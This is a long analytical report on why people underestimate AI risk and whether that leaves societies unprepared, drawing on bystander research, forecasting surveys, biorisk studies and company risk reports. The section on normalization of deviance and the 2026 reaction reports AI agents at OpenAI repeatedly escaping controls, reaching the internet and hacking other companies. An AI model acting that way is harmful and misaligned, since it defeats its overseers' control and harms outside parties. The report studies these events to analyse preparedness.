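Later research suggests that groups are most passive when it is unclear whether anything is wrong. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that people helped less when others were present, by about a third of a standard deviation. The difference was smaller when the situation seemed dangerous. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which a man became violent towards a woman. When he was small, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he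 was large and frightening, the figures were 44% and 40%. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites an analysis of security-camera footage from three countries, which found that bystanders stepped in during nine out of ten violent incidents.

These studies are about helping strangers, so they apply only loosely to opinions about a technology. But people rely on each other most when a danger is ambiguous, and the danger from AI is at least as ambiguous as smoke from a vent.

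### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) bases an argument about AI on the smoke experiment. He points out that a ringing fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms are false. People leave anyway because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody will look foolish for going. He concludes that people mistake their worry about what others will think of them for uncertainty about the smoke.

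He predicts that no event will do the same for AGI. Any sign short of AGI itself will be open to dispute, so there will never be a moment when everyone agrees that it is time to act. He gives several reasons:

- Even inventors have misjudged how close they were. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, two years before he and his brother flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one.
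- Progress depends on the people who know most. Someone with average knowledge of a field can't see how close the leaders are.
- Experts judge the difficulty of future work by their present tools. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field had been able to do with neural networks about five years earlier.

He also thinks that experts' forecasts partly reflect what sounds respectable. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked the panellists to name the least impressive thing AI definitely could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

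His other example is a survey in which AI researchers gave very different dates depending on the wording. Those asked about occupations expected an even chance that machines could do all of them in 121 years, while those asked about tasks expected the same in 44 years. Readers of the essay offered a more mundane explanation. The people asked about occupations had just given dates for several individual jobs, including one they expected to be especially hard to automate, and may have wanted their last answer to be consistent with those dates.

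Yudkowsky suggests a way for people to check their own motives. They can imagine a world where they give AGI the same probability as they do now, but everyone else shares that estimate and agrees on what to do about it. If acting would feel much easier in that world, something other than the probability is making them hesitate.

### Grace's reply

Grace accepts that people hide their fear in company, but doubts that fire alarms solve this problem or that people need them. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, an alarm sounded as well, and people sitting with actors still stayed put. The psychologist in the film told her that the participants were real, but his team never wrote up the results. A 1979 fire in a Woolworths shop in Manchester killed ten people, all of whom had been in the restaurant. An evacuation expert said that some diners who had paid for their meals thought they had time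 to finish, despite the smoke and the alarms.

Grace thinks alarms work mainly in more ordinary ways. They wake people up, make an unbearable noise, and carry the authority of whoever runs the building. They also give a nervous person an impersonal reason to get up and look around. Evidence about AI can gradually give people a similar reason to raise their concerns, since "have you seen what this model can do?" is easier to say than "I'm frightened".

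Grace also questions whether the groups in the smoke room made a mistake. There was no fire, so the people who stayed were right. Groups may have better judgement than nervous individuals, and the experiment can't rule this out.

In Grace's account, concern usually grows through conversation. Someone mentions a smell, someone else agrees, and a third person goes to check. Two groups of scientists acted on risks without needing a single event that convinced everybody. Scientists were already worried about the ozone layer when a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences led to bans on the chemicals responsible. A few biologists warned about recombinant DNA, and the field held its Asilomar conference on the risks even though other scientists opposed them until the end.

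One reader of Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* replied that both writers could be right. The reader argued that alarms are rare because somebody has to build them, and that this is the problem. Grace had similarly suggested that people choose measurable warning signs for AI in advance and agree on what to do if they appear.

### The public reaction of 2026

In September 2026, warnings from staff at AI companies put human extinction in the headlines. Garfinkle (2026) wrote in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* that the message was old, but people were now scared enough to believe it. The former Canadian MP Charlie Angus (2026) wrote in *THE ALARM BELLS ARE RINGING* that, for the first time in memory, Democrats and Republicans were both talking about the need for action.

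Other writers disagreed at once. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, said the coverage served to divert attention from the failure of American regulators. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, thought anxiety about AI was rational but called the recent conversation "absurd and irresponsible". Jacob Coxon had written the most widely read of the warnings when he resigned from Anthropic, and Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that he had not explained what anyone should do.

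Yudkowsky was right that no event would settle the matter. But his standard was very high, because almost nothing produces universal agreement, and governments often act without it. Grace's account fits what happened better. Individuals staked their reputations, which made it easier for others to speak up.

Yudkowsky had also expected that any general panic would come by coincidence and focus on trivial dangers. The September alarm was about extinction, and it followed a summer of real incidents. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, recounts how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Yudkowsky thought the signs might become blatant very shortly before AGI arrived, but this prediction can't be judged yet because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive soon after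 late 2026.

Two months later, the software blogger Alex Wennerberg went to a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx and asked why people who fear extinction and people who oppose data centres have so little to do with each other. The audience laughed. Wennerberg (2026) concludes in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that very few ordinary people take the predictions seriously.

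In a September Quinnipiac poll, however, 73% of Americans said they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. An audience of technology critics may be unusual, or people who tell a pollster they are "concerned" may not be very worried. Some of those who laughed may also have been privately worried and thought nobody else was. A survey could test for this pluralistic ignorance by asking people how worried they are and how worried they think others are.

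### Looking gullible

Experts may look foolish for years if they predict a revolution that doesn't come. Missing one that does come is safer for their reputations, because many of their peers usually miss it too. Coxon gave the most direct testimony that this difference affects what people say about AI. In a passage that Angus quotes, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit in private that they are afraid. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that staff there earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. However, Coxon had worked at the company for only four months, and outsiders can't check private conversations.

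If people wait for others to speak first, public opinion can change much faster than private opinion. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with an example that can be adapted to experts. Suppose ten experts are equally worried, but the first will speak up unprompted, the second once one other person has, the third once two others have, and so on. All ten end up speaking. If the second expert had needed two others to speak first, only the first would have spoken. A profession's silence is therefore weak evidence that its members are unworried, and a sudden outcry may not mean that they have learned anything new.

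### Sides, professions and the press

Grace argues that social pressure changes once enough people have taken a position. People care most about criticism from their own side, so a fear that one camp shares becomes easy to express within that camp and embarrassing to express outside it. Grace's main example is climate change.

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe think dislike of AI could lead to lasting denial of what it can do. They suggest that many people who dislike AI will come to believe it is bad in every respect, including at its job. Businesses would then hide or avoid AI to keep customers happy, or offer only the cheapest kind, so people would rarely see a good system and would keep their low opinion. Praise for AI's abilities would also sound like advertising for its makers. Paris Marx comes close to that last view. According to Wennerberg, Marx has described apocalypse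 scenarios as a "science fictional storyline" that hypes the companies' products.

This hypothesis is plausible but has little evidence behind it. Its supporters point to people online who dismiss genuine footage of humanoid robots as computer-generated, but some robot footage is computer-generated, so suspicion can be sensible. Polls give the hypothesis limited support. Democrats are both more negative about AI than Republicans and less impressed by its abilities, but that pattern would also appear if a low opinion of AI's abilities caused the dislike. Three-quarters of the public also expect somebody to build expert-level AI, which is hard to reconcile with widespread denial. Researchers could test the hypothesis by showing people the same AI demonstration, telling some that it came from a company and others that it came from a critic of the industry, and then asking what the AI had done.

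Working in AI can lower people's expectations of it, even without politics. Companies pay AI engineers to work on whatever is still hard, so the job feels just as difficult every year, however fast the field is moving. Yudkowsky argues that engineers who wait for the work to feel easy before believing in rapid progress will believe in it too late.

Mounk thinks that respected media outlets give far too much space to articles belittling AI, whereas Bode thinks they are obsessed with doomsday. They could both be right, since Mounk wrote before the alarm of 2026 and was discussing AI's abilities rather than its dangers, but neither counted articles. Most articles in Mounk's own magazine, Persuasion, don't mention AI. Those that do often attract surprisingly few readers, and he finds it hard to identify the right experts to talk to. So even an editor who is convinced that AI is as important as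 the Industrial Revolution can publish little about it, and readers may take the lack of coverage as a sign that nothing much is happening.

### Moving the standard after a success

AI researchers have long complained that people stop calling something AI once a machine can do it. This is known as the AI effect, and it can make a group's low opinion of AI impossible to disprove, because the group takes every success as proof that the task never needed intelligence.

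Yudkowsky, who is no sceptic about AI, partly defends the habit on the grounds that the first impressive tasks machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. Suppose experts list 100 tasks that they think require human-level intelligence, and are wrong about five. Machines will probably master those five first, even though the experts were right about the other 95. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, mainly showed that a computer can play superb chess by methods that are useless for most other things.

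This defence weakens as AI succeeds at more tasks, especially if one general method accounts for them all. Even if the experts were wrong about five tasks on the list, that does not explain away the fiftieth. Yudkowsky was more impressed by AlphaGo than by Deep Blue because AlphaGo's techniques were more general. Current language models write programs, prove theorems and translate with much the same method, so redefining each of these tasks separately is no longer convincing.

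Yudkowsky also underestimated how soon a machine could do one of these tasks without being an AGI. In 2017 he treated an AI that seemed smart in conversation as practically the same as AGI. After ChatGPT came to seem smart in conversation, a reader commented on the essay to ask whether it was an AGI or only looked like one. Most people concluded that conversation was easier than they had thought, and they were right to move the standard.

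It is unclear how often people do this unfairly. In the closest experiments, by Santoro and Monin, reading about AI didn't make people think less of logic.

### When warnings become routine

Organisations can also keep dismissing warning signs as evidence builds up. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and engineers and managers gradually came to see the damage as acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which an unsafe practice becomes ordinary because nothing terrible follows, and people misread or ignore the warning signs for years.

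A clean safety record can hide a serious risk. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If every flight had carried a 1-in-25 risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights would have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. NASA's 24 safe flights therefore couldn't rule out a risk far too high for airline travel. Individuals make a similar mistake when they treat a near miss as proof of safety, but in an organisation the mistake becomes part of procedures, and new staff learn it as normal practice. A culture of silence makes the problem worse, and some writers blame such a culture for the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019.

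AI companies have had incidents that could lead to such a habit. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien describe agents repeatedly escaping OpenAI's controls from May 2026, and say the company gave only a partial account at the end of July. After enough escapes that do little damage, a company's staff may stop treating an escape as an emergency.

Evidence that this has happened would be a change in the company's own standard, such as an event that would have stopped work in 2025 but led only to a routine report in 2026. A series of incidents alone doesn't prove it. If engineers became used to the danger, they wouldn't be dismissing AI's capabilities, because engineers who see agents break out every month know very well how capable they are.

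### Whether believers are any safer

Pluralistic ignorance can sustain alarm as easily as calm. Grace lists many situations that feel as awkward as being the first to leave a smoky room, such as wearing a cape in public, or walking out of a meeting because money seems to be falling from the sky outside. In each case, the person stands out. In a group that expects superintelligence within two years, someone who says it will take 40 years also stands out, and members who privately agree may say nothing.

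Members of such a group also tend to rely on the same evidence, as forecasters did when they moved their dates earlier after METR's report in November 2026. If ten friends read the same report and all give someone the same date, that person has heard one opinion. A student in the smoke room is in a similar position when his two companions are both watching him.

The fire alarm argument can add to the problem, because if a lack of agreement never counts against a danger, people can use the argument to defend any fear. The broader hypothesis that Grace examines, that shame about looking afraid makes people too relaxed, could be applied just as widely. Grace invites readers to try it on soil loss, spiders and a conspiracy theory about politicians who drink children's blood, without saying which deserve more worry. Grace advises people to allow for the pressure to seem calm and then look at the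 evidence for the particular danger.

Groups that believe AGI is coming can also move the standard. They can count every new result as a step towards it and every failure as temporary, and can get so used to missed predictions that another one doesn't bother them. The AI Futures Project has avoided at least part of this, since its forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later.

Yudkowsky's check on motives applies equally to people who expect AGI very soon. They can imagine having the same evidence but working among people who all think AGI is decades away, and ask whether they would still make the same forecast. To test whole groups, researchers could collect forecasts from AI company staff, safety researchers and prominent critics, attaching names to half of each group's forecasts and keeping the rest anonymous. If critics gave earlier dates anonymously than under their names,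 they would be hiding some belief in AI's progress, while later anonymous dates from safety researchers would mean they were hiding some doubt.

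## Does underestimating AI leave societies less prepared?

Underestimating AI leaves a society less prepared only if a more accurate forecast would have led someone to act differently. Often it would not have, because people fail to prepare even for dangers they fully expect. Some of the clearest lapses of 2026 happened inside companies that knew what their models could do. No published study appears to have measured both beliefs about AI and preparations for it in the same organisations, so the evidence comes from research on natural hazards, surveys of experts and a few recent cases.

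### Worry without preparation

*The Risk Perception Paradox* (Wachinger, Renn and colleagues, 2013) reviewed research on floods, droughts, earthquakes, volcanic eruptions, wildfires and landslides. Personal experience and trust in authorities had the most influence on how dangerous people thought a hazard was. But people who considered a hazard dangerous often did not prepare for it.

Wachinger and colleagues offer three explanations for why people who know about a flood risk may not prepare for it. Some accept the risk because they like living beside the river. Others leave protection to somebody else, such as the agency that maintains the flood wall. Others want to prepare but lack the money or don't own the house. People also need to believe that a recommended action would reduce the harm, a belief called response efficacy. Someone who thinks sandbags leak has no reason to buy them, even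 if the forecast frightens them.

Surveys may make the link between worry and preparation look weaker than it is. A family that has moved its boiler upstairs and bought insurance has less to fear from a flood, so it may truthfully report a lower risk than the unprepared family next door. Researchers who interview both families once will find that the calmer one is better prepared, even if worry made it act. They would need to interview the same families before and after any preparations to see the effect of worry.

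People can also be well protected from a risk they don't worry about. A tenant who never thinks about fire, but whose landlord is legally required to fit smoke alarms, is safer than an anxious tenant without alarms.

Individuals can do little to prepare for advanced AI. Most Americans tell pollsters that they fear AI, but no household can screen orders for dangerous biological material or inspect an unreleased model. Governments and companies have to do these things, so the public's safety may depend more on whether they act than on whether the public fears or dismisses AI. The beliefs of officials, company leaders and the experts who advise them therefore matter most.

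### When an error changes the decision

Meteorologists use a simple model, the cost-loss rule, to judge whether a forecast is good enough to act on. If preparing costs C and would avert a loss of L, it is worth preparing when the probability p of the danger satisfies

p > C ÷ L

Suppose a plan costs $5 million and would avert a loss of $100 million, so it is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 5%. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. If they had given this loss the same probabilities, the superforecasters would have done nothing and the experts would have paid for the plan. So would someone who put the chance at 60%, which means the much larger gap between 8.6% and 60% would not have changed the decision. If the plan had cost only $1 million, all three would have bought it.

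An error therefore changes the decision only when it puts the forecast on the wrong side of the threshold. The size of the error affects how expensive the wrong decision is. If the true chance is 8.6%, doing nothing costs $8.6 million on average instead of $5 million. If the true chance is 60%, it costs $60 million.

The rule is harder to apply to catastrophes, because L can be so large that almost any probability seems to justify almost any expense. Anyone applying it to a catastrophe needs evidence both that the danger is real and that the plan would work.

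Timing matters too. Suppose that a preparation takes T years, that a capability arrives in year A, and that a forecaster expects it in a later year, F, and plans to be ready just in time. If the forecaster starts work at once when the capability arrives early, the period without protection is

the smaller of F − A and T

Suppose a safeguard takes three years to put in place, and the capability it guards against arrives in 2026. A forecaster who expected the capability in 2028 would have started in 2025 and been exposed for two years. One who expected it in 2040 would have started only when it arrived in 2026 and been exposed for three years. The second forecast's error was seven times as large but led to only one extra year of exposure. If the safeguard took a month to put in place, neither error would matter much.

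Underestimating AI leaves people exposed for at most the time it takes to prepare, provided they notice when the capability arrives. Someone who keeps denying it after the evidence is public does not start preparing, and the exposure lasts as long as the denial does. Dismissal can therefore leave people exposed for much longer than underestimation.

### Biological risk

The best evidence on a specific danger comes from a 2025 study in which the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, either deliberately or by accident, and how various AI abilities and safeguards would change it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers:

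| Situation | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| As they expected things to be | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving practical laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on the sale of synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

Most of the experts surveyed did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. Within months, the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already could. By their own estimates, the experts should have been planning for about five times the risk they had given.

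The safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added in the influenza scenario. They include making models harder to trick into giving dangerous help, keeping the most capable models closed so nobody can remove their protections, and requiring sellers of synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders.

The cost-loss rule shows how much the experts' error should have mattered. Suppose that such an epidemic would do $1 trillion of damage. At a risk of 0.3% a year, even a perfect safeguard would be worth at most $3 billion a year. Safeguards that cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points would be worth up to $8.5 billion a year. An official who believed the 0.3% forecast might therefore wrongly reject a safeguard that cost $5 billion a year. But checking customers probably costs far less than $3 billion a year, so it may well have been worth doing under either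 forecast. If a country did not require these checks, bad forecasting is unlikely to be the whole reason.

At least one company took precautions without waiting for the experts to change their minds. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon, though it had not shown that the model could.

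A later experiment suggests that the experts' alarm at the test score would have been premature. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. It chose at random which of them could use AI models as well as the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report what 77 forecasters had expected:

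| Share of novices completing all three main tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The two results probably differ by one success, four against five, so the trial could not have detected a modest benefit. It also used models from the summer of 2025, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. Even so, it shows that specialists in the same field, who had underestimated how soon AI would pass a demanding test, then overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab.

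Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell by only a third, from 0.3% to 0.2%, even though the forecasters had overestimated the success rate with AI about fivefold. A mistake about what AI can do may therefore have little effect on a person's view of the risk, because many other things have to happen before anyone is harmed.

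### Cyber defence

In April 2026 Anthropic judged that its new Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. Some people suspected a publicity stunt. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws. A security team that had planned by the earlier trend could have prepared up to seven months too late.

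The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers were mostly combining automated tools with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to better models. The centre judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but were not a new kind of attack, and that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all of them.

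Project Glasswing is an example of preparation that depended on taking an AI capability seriously. Nobody can yet say how much harm it prevented, because the participating organisations were not a random sample and repairing a flaw leaves no record of any attack the repair prevented.

The autumn attacks are weaker evidence that underestimating AI causes harm, because their victims lacked protections that security specialists had recommended for decades, since before anybody expected AI to hack anything. Some victims may have had sensible reasons for going without. If protection costs a small firm $50,000 a year and a break-in would cost it $1 million, protection is worth buying only if the chance of a break-in that year is above 5%. A firm with a 2% chance could reasonably go without. If cheap AI raises the chance to 8%, the firm should buy protection, but managers who think AI is useless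 will not see why. Surveys of firms that did and did not tighten their security in 2026 could show how often this happened.

### What Anthropic told the public

AI companies are a useful test because their staff are the least likely to underestimate AI. If underestimating AI were the main cause of poor preparation, these companies should be well prepared.

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. One risk it assesses is that AI could speed up AI research so much that safety work falls behind. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR criticised how the February 2026 report treated this risk, arguing that it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it. METR also doubted how reliable staff surveys are for assessing this risk.

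The next report, in August, was 186 pages long. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

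METR also read a private version of the August report, which was less reassuring than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording thus understated how close Anthropic was to its own threshold.

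METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected of future models.

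A difference of 0.03 is trivial compared with the uncertainty. Brinsa reports that METR's main estimate was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A company that acts only when its central estimate passes 2 is in effect waiting until there is about a 50% chance that the true value is above 2. Under the cost-loss rule, the company should act much sooner if the danger is serious and the response is fairly cheap.

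Anthropic's managers had written the franker version themselves, so they had not dismissed what their models could do. The estimates that were too low came from people outside the company. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Neither Greenblatt nor METR had seen the data, so they could not have taken it into account.

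According to METR, Anthropic's reason for its redactions is that the details could help other developers go faster. Publishing them might help governments prepare, but also shorten the time they have to do it. Showing the evidence to officials in confidence would avoid most of this problem. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena it.

Beliefs about capability explain another lapse even less. The August report disclosed that Anthropic had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier, a program that screens conversations for chemical and biological misuse. The company had taken the danger seriously enough to build the safeguard, but then failed to check that it was working.

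### Governments and incomplete evidence

Governments have to decide earlier than companies, with less information. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and written with about 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is clear may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait, the harm may come first. The evidence can also change a great deal between editions of the report. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a blog post on the 2026 edition, describes a fundamental shift over the previous year in AI's relationship with biological research.

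The dilemma is worst for slow, expensive preparations and less severe for ones that are cheap or easy to reverse, since a government can drop those if the danger does not appear. Faster progress makes it worse. If AI improves at twice the old rate, a law that takes two years to pass has to deal with what would once have been four years of change.

One answer is to agree in advance on what would trigger action, as Anthropic's threshold does. Officials then don't have to argue about whether AI is impressive in general. But someone still has to assess honestly whether the trigger has been met and publish the result, and the August report shows how much the choice of words can matter.

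Governments have done more to require reporting of AI incidents than one might expect, given the public argument over whether AI works. A California law from September 2025 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and to alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general models to report serious incidents.

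Besides reporting, an emergency plan has to settle who may order a company to switch off a model, how officials would reach its engineers at night, and how a hospital would manage if an attack disabled its computers. Officials can't work these things out in the first hours of an attack, so low forecasts of AI capabilities could do real damage if they lead officials to put off planning. But much of this planning doesn't depend on forecasts of AI, because a hospital that can run on paper for a week is ready for an attack by an AI agent or a human hacker, or for a long power cut.

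### What economists would do about it

Preparing for job losses should depend on forecasts more than most things do. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed several groups between October 2025 and February 2026, asking for their forecasts and their views on six policies. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. In the survey's "rapid" scenario for 2030, AI outdoes people at most mental and physical tasks.

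| Group | Average chance of rapid progress by 2030 | Median forecast of adults in the labour force, 2050 | Support a basic income | Support a job guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 58.3% | 37.4% | 13.7% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 58.2% | 39.5% | 28.9% |
| General public | 18.1% | 60.0% | 47.9% | 57.1% |

The basic income would pay every adult $1,000 a month, and the job guarantee would offer a federal job to anyone who wanted one. Political values and views about how well such schemes work probably explain more of the differences in support than forecasts of AI do. The public gave the highest chance of rapid progress and was keenest on both policies, which is consistent with the idea that people who expect more of AI want to prepare more. But the rest of the table does not fit that idea. The public expected more people to remain in the labour force than economists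 did, yet was four times as likely to support a job guarantee. Superforecasters expected slightly less rapid progress than economists and were twice as likely to support the guarantee.

These comparisons are between groups, and Karger and colleagues asked about support for policies without telling people which scenario to assume. The researchers could learn more by asking the same people which policies they would want if rapid progress were certain.

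Persuading economists that AI will be highly capable might not alarm them much. They already gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress, yet they forecast economic growth of 2.5% a year, close to the recent rate. Even when they were told to assume the rapid scenario, their median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was 6%, compared with 5% otherwise. Most of their disagreement about the long-run economy came from different views of what capable AI would do to it, rather than of how capable AI would become.

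Retraining for displaced workers was popular in every group, and 71.8% of the economists supported it, but they thought the United States was unlikely to adopt it soon. Their median estimate of the chance of adoption by the end of 2026 was no higher than 15% for any of the six policies, and under 1% for the basic income and the job guarantee. Some respondents thought that politicians would act only after AI had caused more disruption.

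### Other reasons for being unprepared

A company can fail to prepare even if its forecasts are perfect. Suppose, as before, that a precaution costs $5 million and would avert a loss of $100 million, but that the company would bear only a tenth of that loss. The precaution is then worthwhile for the company only if the chance of the loss is above 50% (5 ÷ 10), while for society it is worthwhile above 5%. A company that correctly puts the chance at 30% will do nothing. A law that made it pay for the harm would change its decision, but a better forecast would not. Competition also discourages preparation, because a company that pauses to test a model may lose customers to one that does not.

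Believing in AI's power can also make the AI race worse. One of the six policies in the economists' study was a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the federal government would spend 0.4% of national output each year on accelerating AI. More economists supported it (55.8%) than supported a basic income. A government that underestimated AI would have little reason to consider such a project. The project's effect on a country's preparedness would depend on how much of the money went to safety and how rivals responded.

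Weak institutions are a third obstacle. An agency may accept forecasts of advanced AI and still lack the staff to inspect a model, the legal power to demand data, or a budget that lasts beyond the next election. Outsiders can mistake this lack of capacity for complacency.

These causes can reinforce one another. Legislators who think AI is a fad are unlikely to fund an agency to monitor it, and companies that oppose regulation have a reason to encourage that opinion. Underestimation may therefore do much of its harm years before a crisis, when budgets are set. Researchers could measure this by comparing legislators' forecasts of AI with their later votes, controlling for party and industry donations.

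Preparing for the wrong danger can also do harm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine caused a rare paralysing illness in roughly one in 100,000 of them. Before COVID-19, British officials recognised the risk of a pandemic and planned extensively, but their plans were too specific to influenza. The official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

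Forecasts of AI are poor enough that the same could easily happen again. Suppose a government had prepared only for AI to help novices make viruses. It would have learned from the Active Site trial that its preparations were early, given the models of 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 it would have found that the attacks were on computers. Checking who buys synthetic genetic material, repairing known software flaws and giving hospitals a way to work offline all help against attackers who have no AI, so these preparations depend least on forecasts of AI. Other preparations, such as controls on AI that improves itself, would be wasted if forecasts are too high and could come too late if forecasts are too low.

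## Which communication strategies have raised preparedness for other hazards?

People are more likely to prepare when someone tells them exactly what to do than when someone only convinces them of the danger, and more likely still when they know others who have taken the same steps. Official orders and building codes have the best record of protecting people, and neither requires everyone to believe in the danger. Frightening messages and clearer statistics can change beliefs and intentions, but researchers have seldom checked whether people then prepared.

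The table puts the strategies in rough order of how well the evidence shows that they change what people do.

| Strategy | Best evidence | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Building codes and other laws | Insurance losses, observed behaviour | Actual protection |
| Orders to evacuate | Surveys after real hurricanes | Actual evacuation |
| Specific advice, backed by other people's example | A small randomised trial, a national survey | Preparations that households reported |
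| Frightening messages | Many experiments, mostly on health | Attitudes, intentions and some behaviour |
| Risks stated over decades | A few experiments | Beliefs, and choices in insurance games |
| Correcting straight-line thinking about growth | A few experiments | Beliefs and support for policies |
| Drills | Individual cases | Survival, but with many other possible causes |

Researchers have recorded evacuation before hurricanes more often than any other behaviour, though it is strictly a response to a warning rather than preparedness.

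### Telling people what to do

Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2012), in *Communicating Actionable Risk for Terrorism and Other Hazards*, argue that officials should describe the actions people should take, which they call communicating actionable risk. Many campaigns instead describe a hazard and hope that people will work out for themselves that they should act.

They surveyed 3,300 American households by telephone in 2007 and 2008 and analysed 2,772 of them. Interviewers asked whether the household had taken four steps: making an emergency plan, stockpiling supplies, buying safety equipment and copying important documents. Households had taken an average of 1.2 steps. Interviewers also asked whether people had received information about each step, how many sources it came from, and whether they knew anyone else who had taken the steps.

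Wood and colleagues used path analysis, which estimates several regressions together so that one factor can act through another. Each link has a coefficient, β. A β of 0.33 means that a household one standard deviation higher on the first measure was about a third of a standard deviation higher on the second, other things being equal. Multiplying the coefficients along an indirect route gives its strength. Adding up all the routes in their model gives these totals:

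| Factor | Direct link to preparation | Indirect links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing people who had prepared | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Receiving advice on specific steps | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Hearing from many sources and channels | None | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The indirect links were through what people knew, how effective they thought the steps were, and how much they looked for and discussed information. Each additional kind of preparation people had seen others make was associated with about a third of an additional step of their own.

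Wood and colleagues conclude that ordinary people who have already prepared are the best advocates of preparedness, and that campaigns should encourage them to talk about it. They also urge officials to repeat the message through as many channels as possible. Their results support this recommendation much less, because the number of sources was only weakly linked to preparation after they controlled for the content of the information.

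The survey can't establish that other people's example caused anyone to prepare. Cautious people may choose cautious friends, or respondents who had already prepared may have persuaded their friends to prepare too. All the preparations were self-reported, and only 35% of eligible households took part.

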